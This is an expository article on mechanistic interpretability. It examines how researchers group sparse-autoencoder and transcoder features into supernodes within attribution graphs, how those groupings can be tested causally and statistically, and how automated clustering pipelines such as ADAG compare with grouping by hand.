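# Grouping neural network features into supernodes, families and hierarchies

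## Why explanations of neural networks put features into groups

In mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research, people explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. They usually find dozens of components that each push weakly towards the same output, rather than one component that does the whole job. To make the explanation readable, they merge these components into groups and describe what each group does. For example, one group might stand for Texas and another might promote the names of capitals. Merging the components doesn't show whether the groups follow structure in the network or only the researcher's sense of what belongs together.

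### Neurons, features and graphs

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It is a stack of layers. Most layers have an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. On each token, it has a single number called its activation, and it adds a fixed direction, multiplied by that number, to the model's running state.

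Explaining a neural network neuron by neuron is difficult because neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper behind much of the work on grouping. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built a toy version with 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each sample is a sum x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where each f is a concept's direction and each a is its strength. On average only about 20 strengths are nonzero, and this sparsity makes it possible to separate the mixture into its concepts.

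A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that researchers train to do the pulling apart. An encoder turns the network's activations h into a long list z that is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from it:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here the function σ sets most entries to zero. Training reduces the error between h and ĥ while keeping few entries active. Each entry of z is a feature, which ideally stands for one property, such as legal terminology. The set of features is the dictionary, and its size is the number of features. The seed is the random starting point of a training run. An SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. In toy data where Korznikov and colleagues made some concepts much rarer than others, their SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions.

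A related tool, the transcoder, also uses sparse features, but to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Its features therefore describe a step of computation. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku fires when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to several later layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer transcoder gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. The cross-layer transcoder thus does some of the grouping before an analyst groups any features.

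An attribution graph combines these pieces for one prompt. Most of its nodes are active features. The rest are the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. An edge's value is the source node's activation times a weight, so a source with activation 2 and weight 0.5 adds 1 to its target's input. In the graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path runs from Dallas through Texas to "Austin".

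Such a graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by intervening on the model. Ablation sets a unit's activation to zero or to its average. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, zeroed a cluster of neurons labelled "Dallas Texas" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, while that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Steering multiplies or adds to an activation to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, doubled the activations of the features for the intermediate state or country in questions of this kind, which made the correct capital more likely.

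### Too many nodes, each with a small share

In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, on the order of a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Pruning a graph more heavily leaves fewer nodes to read, but the graph then explains less. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' loosest setting kept 236 nodes and had a completeness score of 0.87, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. Their tightest setting kept 27 nodes and scored 0.58. Patel and colleagues had about 585 features per graph at one setting and 40 to 80 at a much stricter one, and they estimated that annotating a graph by hand takes one to two researcher-hours. Pruned graphs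 can also be large for image generators. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces one, they keep a median of 310 nodes for features on the image side and 493 for features on the text side.

A typical node also contributes little on its own. Arora and colleagues ablated whole clusters of neurons one at a time, and most of these ablations barely changed the top outputs. Ameisen and colleagues describe single features as "partial contributors" to a component of the mechanism. In their prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features fire on "Digital", each for different cases and contexts of the word. For the acronym, it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three features feed the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues merged such nodes into a supernode, a set of nodes that the analyst treats as one. One likely source of the near-duplicates is feature splitting,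 in which a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one had a single general feature.

### Partitions, overlapping types and hierarchies

Groupings take different forms, which limit what they can express. A partition puts every unit in exactly one group, so if a neuron has two roles, the partition can show only one of them. ADAG produces a partition. For the state-capital questions, Arora and colleagues set the number of clusters to 64, and the algorithm assigned each neuron to one cluster. Many groupings in practice are looser because the analyst leaves units out. On graphs of roughly 585 features, Patel and colleagues' software placed about 208 in groups and dropped the rest.

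When types overlap, a unit can have several labels. Researchers studying arithmetic in neural networks sort neurons by heuristic type, where each type is a rule such as "the result lies between 150 and 180". A neuron that follows this rule and also prefers even results can count under both types, so the counts in a chart of types can add up to more than the number of neurons.

A hierarchy has groups inside groups. For example, features for Austin and Sacramento might belong to a group for state capitals, which belongs to a larger group for cities. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) describe the standard way to build a hierarchy in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. Each item starts in its own group, and the method repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until one is left. Cutting the resulting tree at some height gives a partition, so the analyst still chooses how coarse the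 groups should be.

The word "family" applies across these forms. It means a set of neurons or features that respond in the same way except for some variation, such as the letter or angle they detect.

### Four tests of a grouping

The separate-measure test checks whether the members of a group are alike on a measure that played no part in grouping them. If a researcher groups features because they fire on similar texts, that similarity can't also be evidence for the group, because the procedure guaranteed it. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) treats such reuse as a case of "double dipping", using the same data to discover clusters and to validate them. Gao and colleagues showed the problem by simulating 100 points of pure noise, letting a clustering algorithm divide them into three groups, and testing whether the groups' averages differed. Across 2,000 such data sets, the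 standard test reported differences far too often.

Holding out data does not solve this problem. If an analyst clusters half of the points and assigns each of the others to the nearest cluster, the assignment itself makes the new groups differ. Gao and colleagues instead correct the test to account for how the clusters were formed. Neural networks often allow a simpler approach, because each unit has several measurable properties. An analyst can group units by the texts that activate them, then check the groups by measuring what happens when the units are ablated.

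The measure used to check a group has to be independent of the one used to form it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who split recorded brain cells by their activity before a treatment and then find that the quiet ones became more active. Chance alone can produce this, because a cell measured at a quiet moment will probably be busier at the next reading. A similar problem can arise in attribution graphs. A feature's outgoing edges are computed from its output direction, so two features in the same layer and position with similar directions will have similar edges, up to scale, and checking one similarity against the other adds almost no evidence.

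A group of features passes the causal-variable test if it acts as one variable, so that its value alone fixes the effect on everything downstream, whatever its parts are doing. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses total cholesterol as an example of a variable that fails. Some diet experiments found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) explains that "raise total cholesterol" is therefore not a well-defined intervention unless one specifies which part goes up. Temperature passes the test, since one can reason about heating a litre of gas without following any of its roughly 10²² molecules.

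In an attribution graph, a group's effect on a target is the sum of each member's activation times its weight on that target. If two features have weights of +3 and −3 and a combined activation of 4, their effect can be anywhere from +12 to −12, depending on how the activation is split between them. If they instead have weights of 3 and 1 on one target and 1 and 3 on another, no single number determines their effect on both targets, even though all the weights are positive. When the members' activations can vary independently, the group acts as one variable only if their outgoing weights are proportional across all targets. If the activations always rise and fall together, the group can appear to meet this condition when it doesn't.

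*Causal abstraction*, the formal theory of when a simple causal model matches a detailed one, gives researchers a way to check a grouping. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes its central tool, the interchange intervention, which replaces internal activations in a run on one input with activations from another. If a group carries "the state", then moving its activations from a prompt about Oakland into the prompt about Dallas should change the output from "Austin" to "Sacramento". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses the share of swaps that come out as predicted to measure how close the match is. Analysts often use a weaker test, in which they scale all members of a group by the same factor and see whether the output moves in the expected direction. A positive result shows that the group matters, but not whether a different mixture with the same total would have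 the same effect.

A grouping is stable if other methods, dictionary sizes and seeds give the same groups. Single features are often unstable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. They found that only 30% of the about 131,000 features in each SAE were shared, and concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

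Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more mixed results in the older model GPT-2. Across 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each, a feature had a close match in another run about 75% of the time on average. Many features came back in nearly every run, and a smaller set in almost none. Although the unstable features differed individually between runs, together they spanned much the same region of the activation space. A group can therefore be stable when its members are not. Two runs of one method can also agree because they share that method's biases, so agreement between different methods should count for more.

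The random-baseline test checks whether a grouping beats a random one with the same number and sizes of groups. Patel and colleagues gave a language model the description of a group and ten feature descriptions, only one of them from the group, and asked it to pick the member. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The model succeeded 22.1% of the time with random groups, 66.6% with groups made by people, and 93.4% with groups made by the full software pipeline. But the pipeline had sorted features by reading the same kind of description, so its lead partly reflects how it made the groups. When the task was to pick out texts that activate the group's features, the pipeline's groups scored 83.2%, groups made by people 81.8%, and random groups 54.7%.

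A baseline can also show that a high score is less impressive than it looks. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs while keeping their feature directions or activation patterns at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.72.

### Found in the model or imposed by the analyst

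Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, distinguishes realist clustering, which aims to discover real structure, from constructive clustering, which divides things up for a practical purpose. Researchers can never tell from data alone which differences count as real, so they have to decide which kind of group they mean. For neural networks, the four tests make that decision concrete. A group is found in the model to the extent that its members agree on a separate measure, it acts as one causal variable, it reappears with other methods and seeds, and it beats a matched random group. It is imposed to the extent that its boundaries come from the analyst's choices, such as the number of clusters or the wording of a label, and other reasonable choices would have worked equally well.

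This is a matter of degree, because a group can pass some of the tests and fail others. Imagine neurons whose preferred results are spread evenly from 0 to 200. The ones between 150 and 180 resemble one another and easily beat a random set, but a cut from 160 to 190 would do just as well. The analyst chose the boundary, even though the ordering is in the network. A group should at least beat random ones. The causal-variable test is probably the hardest of the four to pass, and it is also the closest to what an arrow between two boxes in a diagram implies.

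Which features belong together also depends on whether the explanation covers one prompt or many. *The circuits research landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath et al., 2025), a review by several laboratories, describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" because they show how a model computes 57 + 39, for example, but do not directly give a general method for x + y. Similarly, the three "Digital" features may work as a unit in an acronym but act separately in a sentence about digital cameras.

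A grouping can fail some of these tests and still be useful. Ameisen and colleagues call their grouping "inherently somewhat subjective" and did not measure how coherent the groups were. But a reader can use a diagram with eight boxes to form a prediction and test it by ablation, which is much harder with a graph of tens of thousands of edges. However, steering the same group on a new prompt may not have the same effect.

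## Supernodes drawn by hand in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues introduce supernodes with a prompt about a fictional organisation. They gave an 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG" with 99% probability. The acronym probably wasn't in its training data, so the model has to build it from the words in the prompt. The model's vocabulary has a special caps-lock token, which makes "DAG" a single token, so one attribution graph can cover the whole answer.

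The simplified diagram of this graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features promote features for saying its first letter in the right place, labelled "say D_", "say _A" and "say _G", where the underscore stands for other letters. These lead to a "say DAG" group, partly through a "say DA_" group, and "say DAG" promotes the output. Other features respond to being inside an acronym. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly by changing where the model's attention goes, which the graph can't show because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

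### Why three "Digital" features became one box

A node in the graph is one feature at one position in the prompt. The three nodes on "Digital" were grouped into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym.

The interactive version of the graph from Ameisen and colleagues includes numbers for checking this merger. The three "Digital" features contribute 0.098, 0.045 and 0.017 to one of the "say DA_" features and, if the features are matched by size, 0.032, 0.014 and 0.008 to a "say DAG" feature. In both cases, the largest contribution is about 60% of the group's total and the second is a little over a quarter. Each feature has the same activation whichever target it feeds, so the similar split means that the outgoing weights are close to proportional, as they need to be for the group to act as one variable. The merger looks sound for these two targets, but this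 check doesn't cover any others.

The "Group" box does worse on the same check. Its three features all increase the "say DAG" feature, by 0.023, 0.013 and 0.007. Two of them slightly decrease the "say DA_" feature (−0.011 and −0.005), while the third increases it (0.007). No single number for the box could determine both effects. The inputs to "say DA_" are small, so leaving that arrow out of a diagram omits little, but features that respond to the same word don't always have the same effects.

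The "Digital" box could also reasonably have included a fourth feature from the graph, labelled for "digital" in compound nouns. This feature contributes 0.016 to the "say DA_" feature, almost as much as the weakest of the box's three members. The analysts may have left it out because it is in layer 9 and the members are in layer 1.

Ameisen and colleagues had no fixed rule for grouping features into supernodes. They grouped features that fire in similar contexts, make the same output tokens more likely, or have similar edges, depending on which property mattered for their claim. They generally wanted a supernode's members to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction so that their effects don't cancel out.

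This flexibility is useful because a single criterion would miss many sensible groups. Features in early layers are easiest to recognise by the words they fire on, and features in late layers by the words they promote. But the flexibility also lets an analyst who expects to find a "say DA_" step look through contexts, output tokens and edges until one of them yields a suitable group.

Other researchers now draw supernodes in much the same way. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for doing so. The user prunes a graph, clicks on nodes to see the texts that activate them most, pins the important ones in a separate pane, and merges and labels those that seem to have similar functions. The essay *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes the merging as intuitive and the refinement as trial and error. The method has spread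 anyway, and in their review of circuits research, Lindsey and colleagues counted more than 7,000 attribution graphs made on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Users can also steer the groups they have drawn, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

### The groups for Dallas and Texas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used hand-drawn supernodes to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. Their dictionary had 30 million features. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they asked whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has simply memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

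They looked at the texts on which each feature fires and sorted the features into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas" and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". A shortcut also runs from "Dallas" towards "Austin" without passing through "Texas", so the model seems to use both routes at once.

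The claim that the model reasons in two steps depends on the grouping, because many features act together as the "Texas" step. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues pushed each group's activations below zero and measured the other groups. Inhibiting "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The model's answers also changed sensibly. Without "Dallas" it named other state capitals, and without "say a capital" it gave words that weren't capitals. Swapping in a group for California made it answer "Sacramento".

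Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured these effects, so they couldn't change the groups to fit the results. However, they could already see the edges when they grouped the features, so agreement with the edges is weaker evidence than agreement with the model's answers. They also chose their examples from the successful cases. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications".

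### Why so many features do similar work

One explanation is that later layers have to write the same signal again to keep it readable. In many models, the running state to which every layer adds grows exponentially from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues observed this growth in their 18-layer model. Before each layer reads the state, the model divides the state by its overall size. If the state doubles in size between two layers and a signal in it stays the same, the second layer receives the signal at half its former strength. Transcoders trained separately on each layer learn a new feature each time the signal is written again, as in the chain of Copenhagen features described earlier.

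If this is the cause, the features carry one signal, and merging them follows the structure of the network quite closely. However, in the Copenhagen case, the features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder hides this loop by collapsing the chain. If the original model has such a loop, the simpler graph shows the wrong mechanism.

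Feature splitting is a second explanation. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found no single "say during" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fired on all twelve of their test prompts. They use supernodes as an ad hoc way to recover a more general level. Training a smaller dictionary would also give more general features, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

Transcoders can also break up a continuous structure. Lindsey and colleagues note in their review that transcoder training rewards preserving information but not its geometry, so a curve along which a model arranges numbers may be split into many separate features. Merging a few of these features gives a larger piece of the curve, but the analyst chooses where that piece starts and ends.

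The groups in the acronym graph probably have more than one of these causes. The three "Digital" features are all in layer 1, so repetition across layers can't explain them, and splitting is more likely. Features in the "say D_" group appear in layers 11, 12 and 13, which would fit repeated amplification. Features that repeat a signal should reappear as a group whenever the signal does. Split features fire on different inputs, so another prompt about something digital may activate a different subset.

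### Calculating an arrow between two supernodes

Once the boxes exist, the arrows between them need weights. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the weight of the arrow from a source group S to a target group T as a weighted average over the members t of the target group:

edge(S → T) = Σₜ eₜxₜ / Σₜ eₜ

Here xₜ is the share of t's total input that comes from all members of S together, and eₜ is the share that comes from outside T.

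Suppose the target group has two members. The first gets 90% of its input from outside the group and 40% from the source. The second gets 50% from outside and 20% from the source. The weight is then

(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.46 / 1.4 ≈ 0.33

A plain average would give 0.30. The formula gives more weight to the first member because more of its input comes from outside the group, which makes it better evidence of what drives the group. In a chain of features that repeat one signal, the later members receive most of their input from the earlier ones, so weighting all members equally would make the original cause look weak.

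The weights of the arrows into a supernode add up to 1 only when its members get no input from one another. If S contained all of the outside sources in the example, xₜ would equal eₜ for each member and the weight would be (0.81 + 0.25) / 1.4, or about 0.76. The source's weight of 0.33 is therefore about 43% of the largest possible for this target, and does not mean that the source supplies a third of the group's outside input.

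Quite different circuits can also produce the same weight. If the first member got 51% of its input from the source and the second got none, the weight would still be 0.33, and the arrow would point to the whole box even though the source affects only one member. Because the formula uses shares of each member's input, it also gives a barely active member as much weight as a very active one with the same external share. The formula adds up the contributions of all the source features, so merging two source groups adds their arrows together, and an analyst can make an arrow thicker by drawing a bigger source box.

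Another difficulty arises when a source promotes one member of a supernode and suppresses another. Ameisen and colleagues' code for pruning graphs takes the absolute value of every input before calculating shares, so such a source appears to have a strong, uniform effect. If the code kept the signs, the two inputs could cancel and the arrow would disappear. It therefore matters that members of a supernode have effects of the same sign, which the analysts preferred but didn't strictly require.

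### Pushing a whole group below zero

To check the arrows, Ameisen and colleagues intervene on the original model with a method they call constrained patching. They first run the model normally and record the output of every MLP layer. They then run it again and, up to a chosen end layer, replace each MLP output with the recorded value plus the change that comes from altering the selected features. After that layer, the model computes its MLP outputs as usual. They keep the attention patterns from the first run throughout.

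The recorded values prevent double counting. A cross-layer feature might write to both layer 2 and layer 3, and some of what layer 3 writes may result from what layer 2 wrote. Adding the feature's change at both layers during a live run could count the same effect twice. But the recorded values also block real effects. If the analysts alter a layer-1 feature and set the end layer to 5, a layer-3 feature will respond, but some or all of the effects of that response in layers 4 and 5 will be lost.

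In the acronym experiment, Ameisen and colleagues set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its normal activation. When they did this to the "Group" supernode, the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%. The most likely output became "ADA", at 85%, followed by "DAM" at 4% and "DAN" at 3%. All three contain D and A but no G, as one would expect from the diagram, although nothing in the diagram explains why "ADA" came first. Inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowered the activation of the "say DA_" group.

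The results support the general picture, but the method makes them look more conclusive than they are. A feature in these dictionaries is either at zero or positive, so a negative activation never occurs in normal use. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest keeps working. The acronym graph gives this some support, because the third-largest input to the "say DA_" feature, at 0.071, is an error node, which represents something the dictionary failed to reproduce. But a strong enough push on many unrelated features might also change an answer. Suppressing random groups of the same size and strength would help distinguish these explanations.

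For each supernode, the analysts also reported the end layer that gave the largest drop in the correct answer. They had to choose the end layer somehow, because the "Analytics" features work mostly through groups in layer 13 and beyond, and extending the recorded values over those layers would block the route the experiment is meant to test. Still, picking the largest of several effects gives a best case. The choice distorts the pattern of effects on other supernodes less, since the analysts selected for the effect on the answer.

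Many of the confirmed arrows were also nearly certain to be confirmed. Suppose the graph has a chain in which feature A promotes B, B promotes C, and C promotes a word. With the attention patterns fixed, inhibiting A will almost automatically lower B, because the edge from A to B already measures that linear effect. When the end layer is the one B reads from, the result is guaranteed to agree with the graph. Only the effects on C and on the word test the graph. At least part of the drop in "say DA_" after inhibiting "Digital" is automatic in this way, because the "Digital" features have direct edges to that group. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

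Supernodes are hard to compare when they differ in size. The "say D_" supernode has six features and "say _A" has one. Inhibiting "say _A" at a strength of −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, but the effect became visible when Ameisen and colleagues increased the strength to −5. "Say _A" also affects the answer indirectly, through "say DA_". A weak response at equal strength might therefore mean that the step is unimportant, that it acts indirectly, or that the supernode has few features.

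Broader tests of single features suggest that the edges are fairly reliable over short distances. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs and compared the results with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ordered the effects perfectly. They also compared how disturbances spread through the original model and through the version with transcoder features. One layer later, the directions of the changes were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A path from a layer-1 "Digital" feature to the final answer is long enough for these differences to matter.

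Results can also depend on the software. By default, the library by Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching, which recalculates the features inside the altered range so that indirect effects can appear there. Ameisen and colleagues warned that this repeated recalculation often lets errors build up. Two people who steer the same supernode could get different results if one used constrained patching and the other used iterative patching.

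### Groups that hold for one prompt

A supernode groups features for one particular prompt, and its members can change between prompts even when the explanation stays the same. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and drew similar diagrams for all three. The groups shared between languages had 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues say that such changes make it hard to study whether a mechanism generalises.

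A grouping can depend on the prompt without being arbitrary. The three "Digital" features feed the same later nodes in similar proportions on the acronym prompt, and that is a fact about the network. The analyst still decides which later nodes matter and how similar the proportions must be. This leaves the analyst less freedom than choosing the groups outright, provided that somebody checks the connections.

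Checking supernodes matters because features that look alike can have quite different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model answered "Green" to a question about the colour of grass. Both fired on similar texts about green, promoted green-related words, and were in similar middle layers. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature fed into features for hexadecimal colour codes, and when the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A supernode labelled "green" could contain both features on either prompt, even though only one of them affected the answer.

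Inhibiting a whole supernode doesn't show whether every member contributes to the answer. If one member is responsible for the answer and another has no effect on it, suppressing both can have the same result as suppressing only the first. The supernode would pass the intervention test, and the analyst would wrongly credit all of its members. Finding the ones that don't contribute requires ablating members separately, or at least comparing their connections.

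Anthropic's researchers also tested how well a feature's appearance predicts its effect. They collected ten sets of three to five similar-looking features. In each set, only one feature changed the answer to a certain prompt, and the researchers asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that did. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5. The score was 0.457 when Claude saw the texts that activate each feature most. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes improved the score only to 0.446, and adding the later features that it influences most improved it to 0.355.

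The test was small, Anthropic presents it as preliminary, and the researchers deliberately chose sets that were hard to tell apart, so it doesn't show that most hand-drawn groups contain features that don't belong. It does suggest that similar texts and similar output words are weak evidence that features belong together causally, and the Dallas groups began from readings of such material. The evidence for the "Digital" group is stronger because its members share connections as well as a word. But even connections left much of the ranking task unsolved, so they can't replace interventions.

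### Features that fit in only one respect

Some supernodes contain features that respond mostly to something other than the supernode's label. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicts "basketball" with 65% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues' "Michael Jordan" supernode includes features sensitive to "Michael", a layer-1 feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features, which fire on unrelated things. One polysemantic feature fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They accept a polysemantic feature if it shares some property relevant to the prompt.

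There is a reasonable case for including the feature. The word "synergy" doesn't appear in the prompt, so its role elsewhere needn't matter here, just as the acronym doesn't depend on whether a "Digital" feature prefers capital letters. If the feature helps to promote "basketball", leaving it out would understate how much of the answer comes from recognising Jordan. Suppressing the whole group also had roughly the effects expected from the diagram, with a large effect on the answer and a smaller one on the separate "sport" group.

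However, a feature adds the same directions to the model's state whether "synergy" or "Michael Jordan" activated it, and only the strength changes. When an analyst reverses the feature, this also reverses any part of its output that doesn't fit the label. The rule for including a feature in a supernode is also very permissive. Every active feature responded to something in the prompt, so an analyst can nearly always find some property that a feature shares with the prompt.

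Including the "synergy" feature seems defensible when explaining this one answer, as long as its edges resemble those of the other features in the group. Suppressing the group with and without it would show how much it contributes. The label would be wrong in a business article about synergy, where the same feature might fire strongly and have nothing to do with basketball. Grouping the "Michael" features with the full-name feature also hides a step in the computation, since the former respond to one word while the latter already combines two.

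### Why clustering didn't replace the analyst

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping features by hand is subjective and expect it to lose information. They call supernodes a "not-very-principled abstraction" and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. Researchers can also mislabel features before grouping them. Even in addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could check every input, they at first thought that features for particular pairs of digits were about the result.

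They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features according to their output directions or the graph's edges, but none of these methods could produce the full range of groups they needed for their explanations. This is understandable, because their own criteria varied so much. The "Digital" features share a word, the "say D_" features share a letter they promote, and the "Michael Jordan" features share little except some connection to Jordan on that prompt. A clustering method with one fixed measure of similarity would have trouble finding all three groups.

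The clustering methods may have failed because they used too few properties to find groups that the network does contain. It's also possible that some of the groups exist only because the analyst changed the definition of similarity from one box to the next. These attempts can't show which explanation is right, because the hand-drawn groups were the standard for judging the clusters.

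## Three automatic ways to build supernodes

In 2026, three teams released software that builds supernodes without an analyst. Each pipeline applies one definition of similarity to every node, but the three definitions are very different. ADAG, the pipeline by Arora and colleagues, groups neurons that draw on the same words in the prompt and push towards the same answers. Patel and colleagues use a language model to group features by their written descriptions. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a few extra prompts.

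All three teams tried their software on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. ADAG groups neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the other two pipelines group transcoder features in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. One of those two uses a separate transcoder for each layer, and the other uses a cross-layer transcoder. None of the teams ran two of these pipelines on the same graph, so we don't know how often they would group the same nodes together.

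### Grouping neurons by their inputs and effects

ADAG starts from the model's five most likely next tokens and their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. It keeps each neuron that accounts for more than 0.5% of the combined logits. ADAG then computes two lists of numbers for each remaining neuron on each prompt. The neuron's input attribution lists how much of its activation comes from each token in the prompt, and its output contribution lists how much it raises or lowers the logit of each candidate answer.

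Arora and colleagues argue that analysts miss distant causes and effects when they rely, as they usually do, on a unit's most activating texts and the tokens it directly promotes. In Llama, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Early neurons also often act at a distance. In layer 0, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position in the text more than half the time.

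ADAG compares two neurons by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. If a is the similarity of the inputs and c is the similarity of the outputs, the neurons' score on one prompt is the harmonic mean:

s = 2ac / (a + c)

ADAG replaces negative values of a and c with 0 before this step. Suppose two neurons have an input similarity of 0.8 and an output similarity of 0.2. Their score is 0.32 / 1 = 0.32, while a plain average would give 0.5. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower value, so two neurons need both similar inputs and similar outputs to score highly. If the output similarity were −0.2, the score would be 0, while the plain average would be 0.3. ADAG can therefore separate a neuron that responds to "Dallas" and promotes "Austin" from one that responds to "Dallas" and suppresses "Austin".

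The pair's final similarity is the average of s over every prompt on which both neurons remain after pruning, or 0 if there is no such prompt. The average doesn't account for how many prompts the pair shares, so two neurons that share one prompt and score 0.9 on it count as more alike than two that average 0.8 over forty prompts.

ADAG comes close to the causal-variable test by comparing output contributions, because members with proportional effects can act as a single variable. However, it compares only their effects on the final answers, and two neurons could promote the same answers through different intermediate nodes.

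The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network and looks for places where the links are weak. It calculates

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where A is the table of similarities, D holds each neuron's total similarity to all the others, and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates, which place strongly linked neurons near one another. A standard method called k-means then divides the points into k clusters. Arora and colleagues chose k by hand. They used 64 clusters for the state capitals, 20 for a set of medical prompts and 256 for two-digit addition.

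### Clusters without clear borders

Because people had always drawn supernodes by hand, there was no agreed standard for a good one. Arora and colleagues proposed three. A cluster's members should have similar profiles, clusters shouldn't differ too much in size, and neurons with opposite effects shouldn't share a cluster. They measured these with the silhouette score, the variation in cluster size (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and the share of pairs within clusters that push every candidate answer in opposite directions. With 64 clusters on the capitals task, some of their results were:

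| Method | Silhouette | Variation in size | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG (harmonic mean) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Plain average, negatives set to 0 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| The same average, without rescaling by D | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| k-means on the joined profiles | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |
| Repeated merging (Ward's method) | −0.05 | 5.18 | 12.4% |

ADAG groups neurons with opposite effects much less often than k-means does, although its design almost guarantees this. Two such neurons get a similarity of 0, so the clustering has no basis for grouping them. The 10.3% for k-means is still informative because it means a simpler method would often put opposed neurons in the same box, and an arrow from that box would be hard to interpret.

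The silhouette score is more of a concern. For each neuron, it compares the average distance to its own cluster (d₁) with the average distance to the nearest other cluster (d₂):

silhouette = (d₂ − d₁) / max(d₁, d₂)

A score near 1 means the neuron is deep inside a well-separated cluster, and a score near 0 means it is on the border between clusters. ADAG's average of 0.19 corresponds to a neuron whose own cluster is only 19% closer than the next one. With 16 clusters, the average was 0.07.

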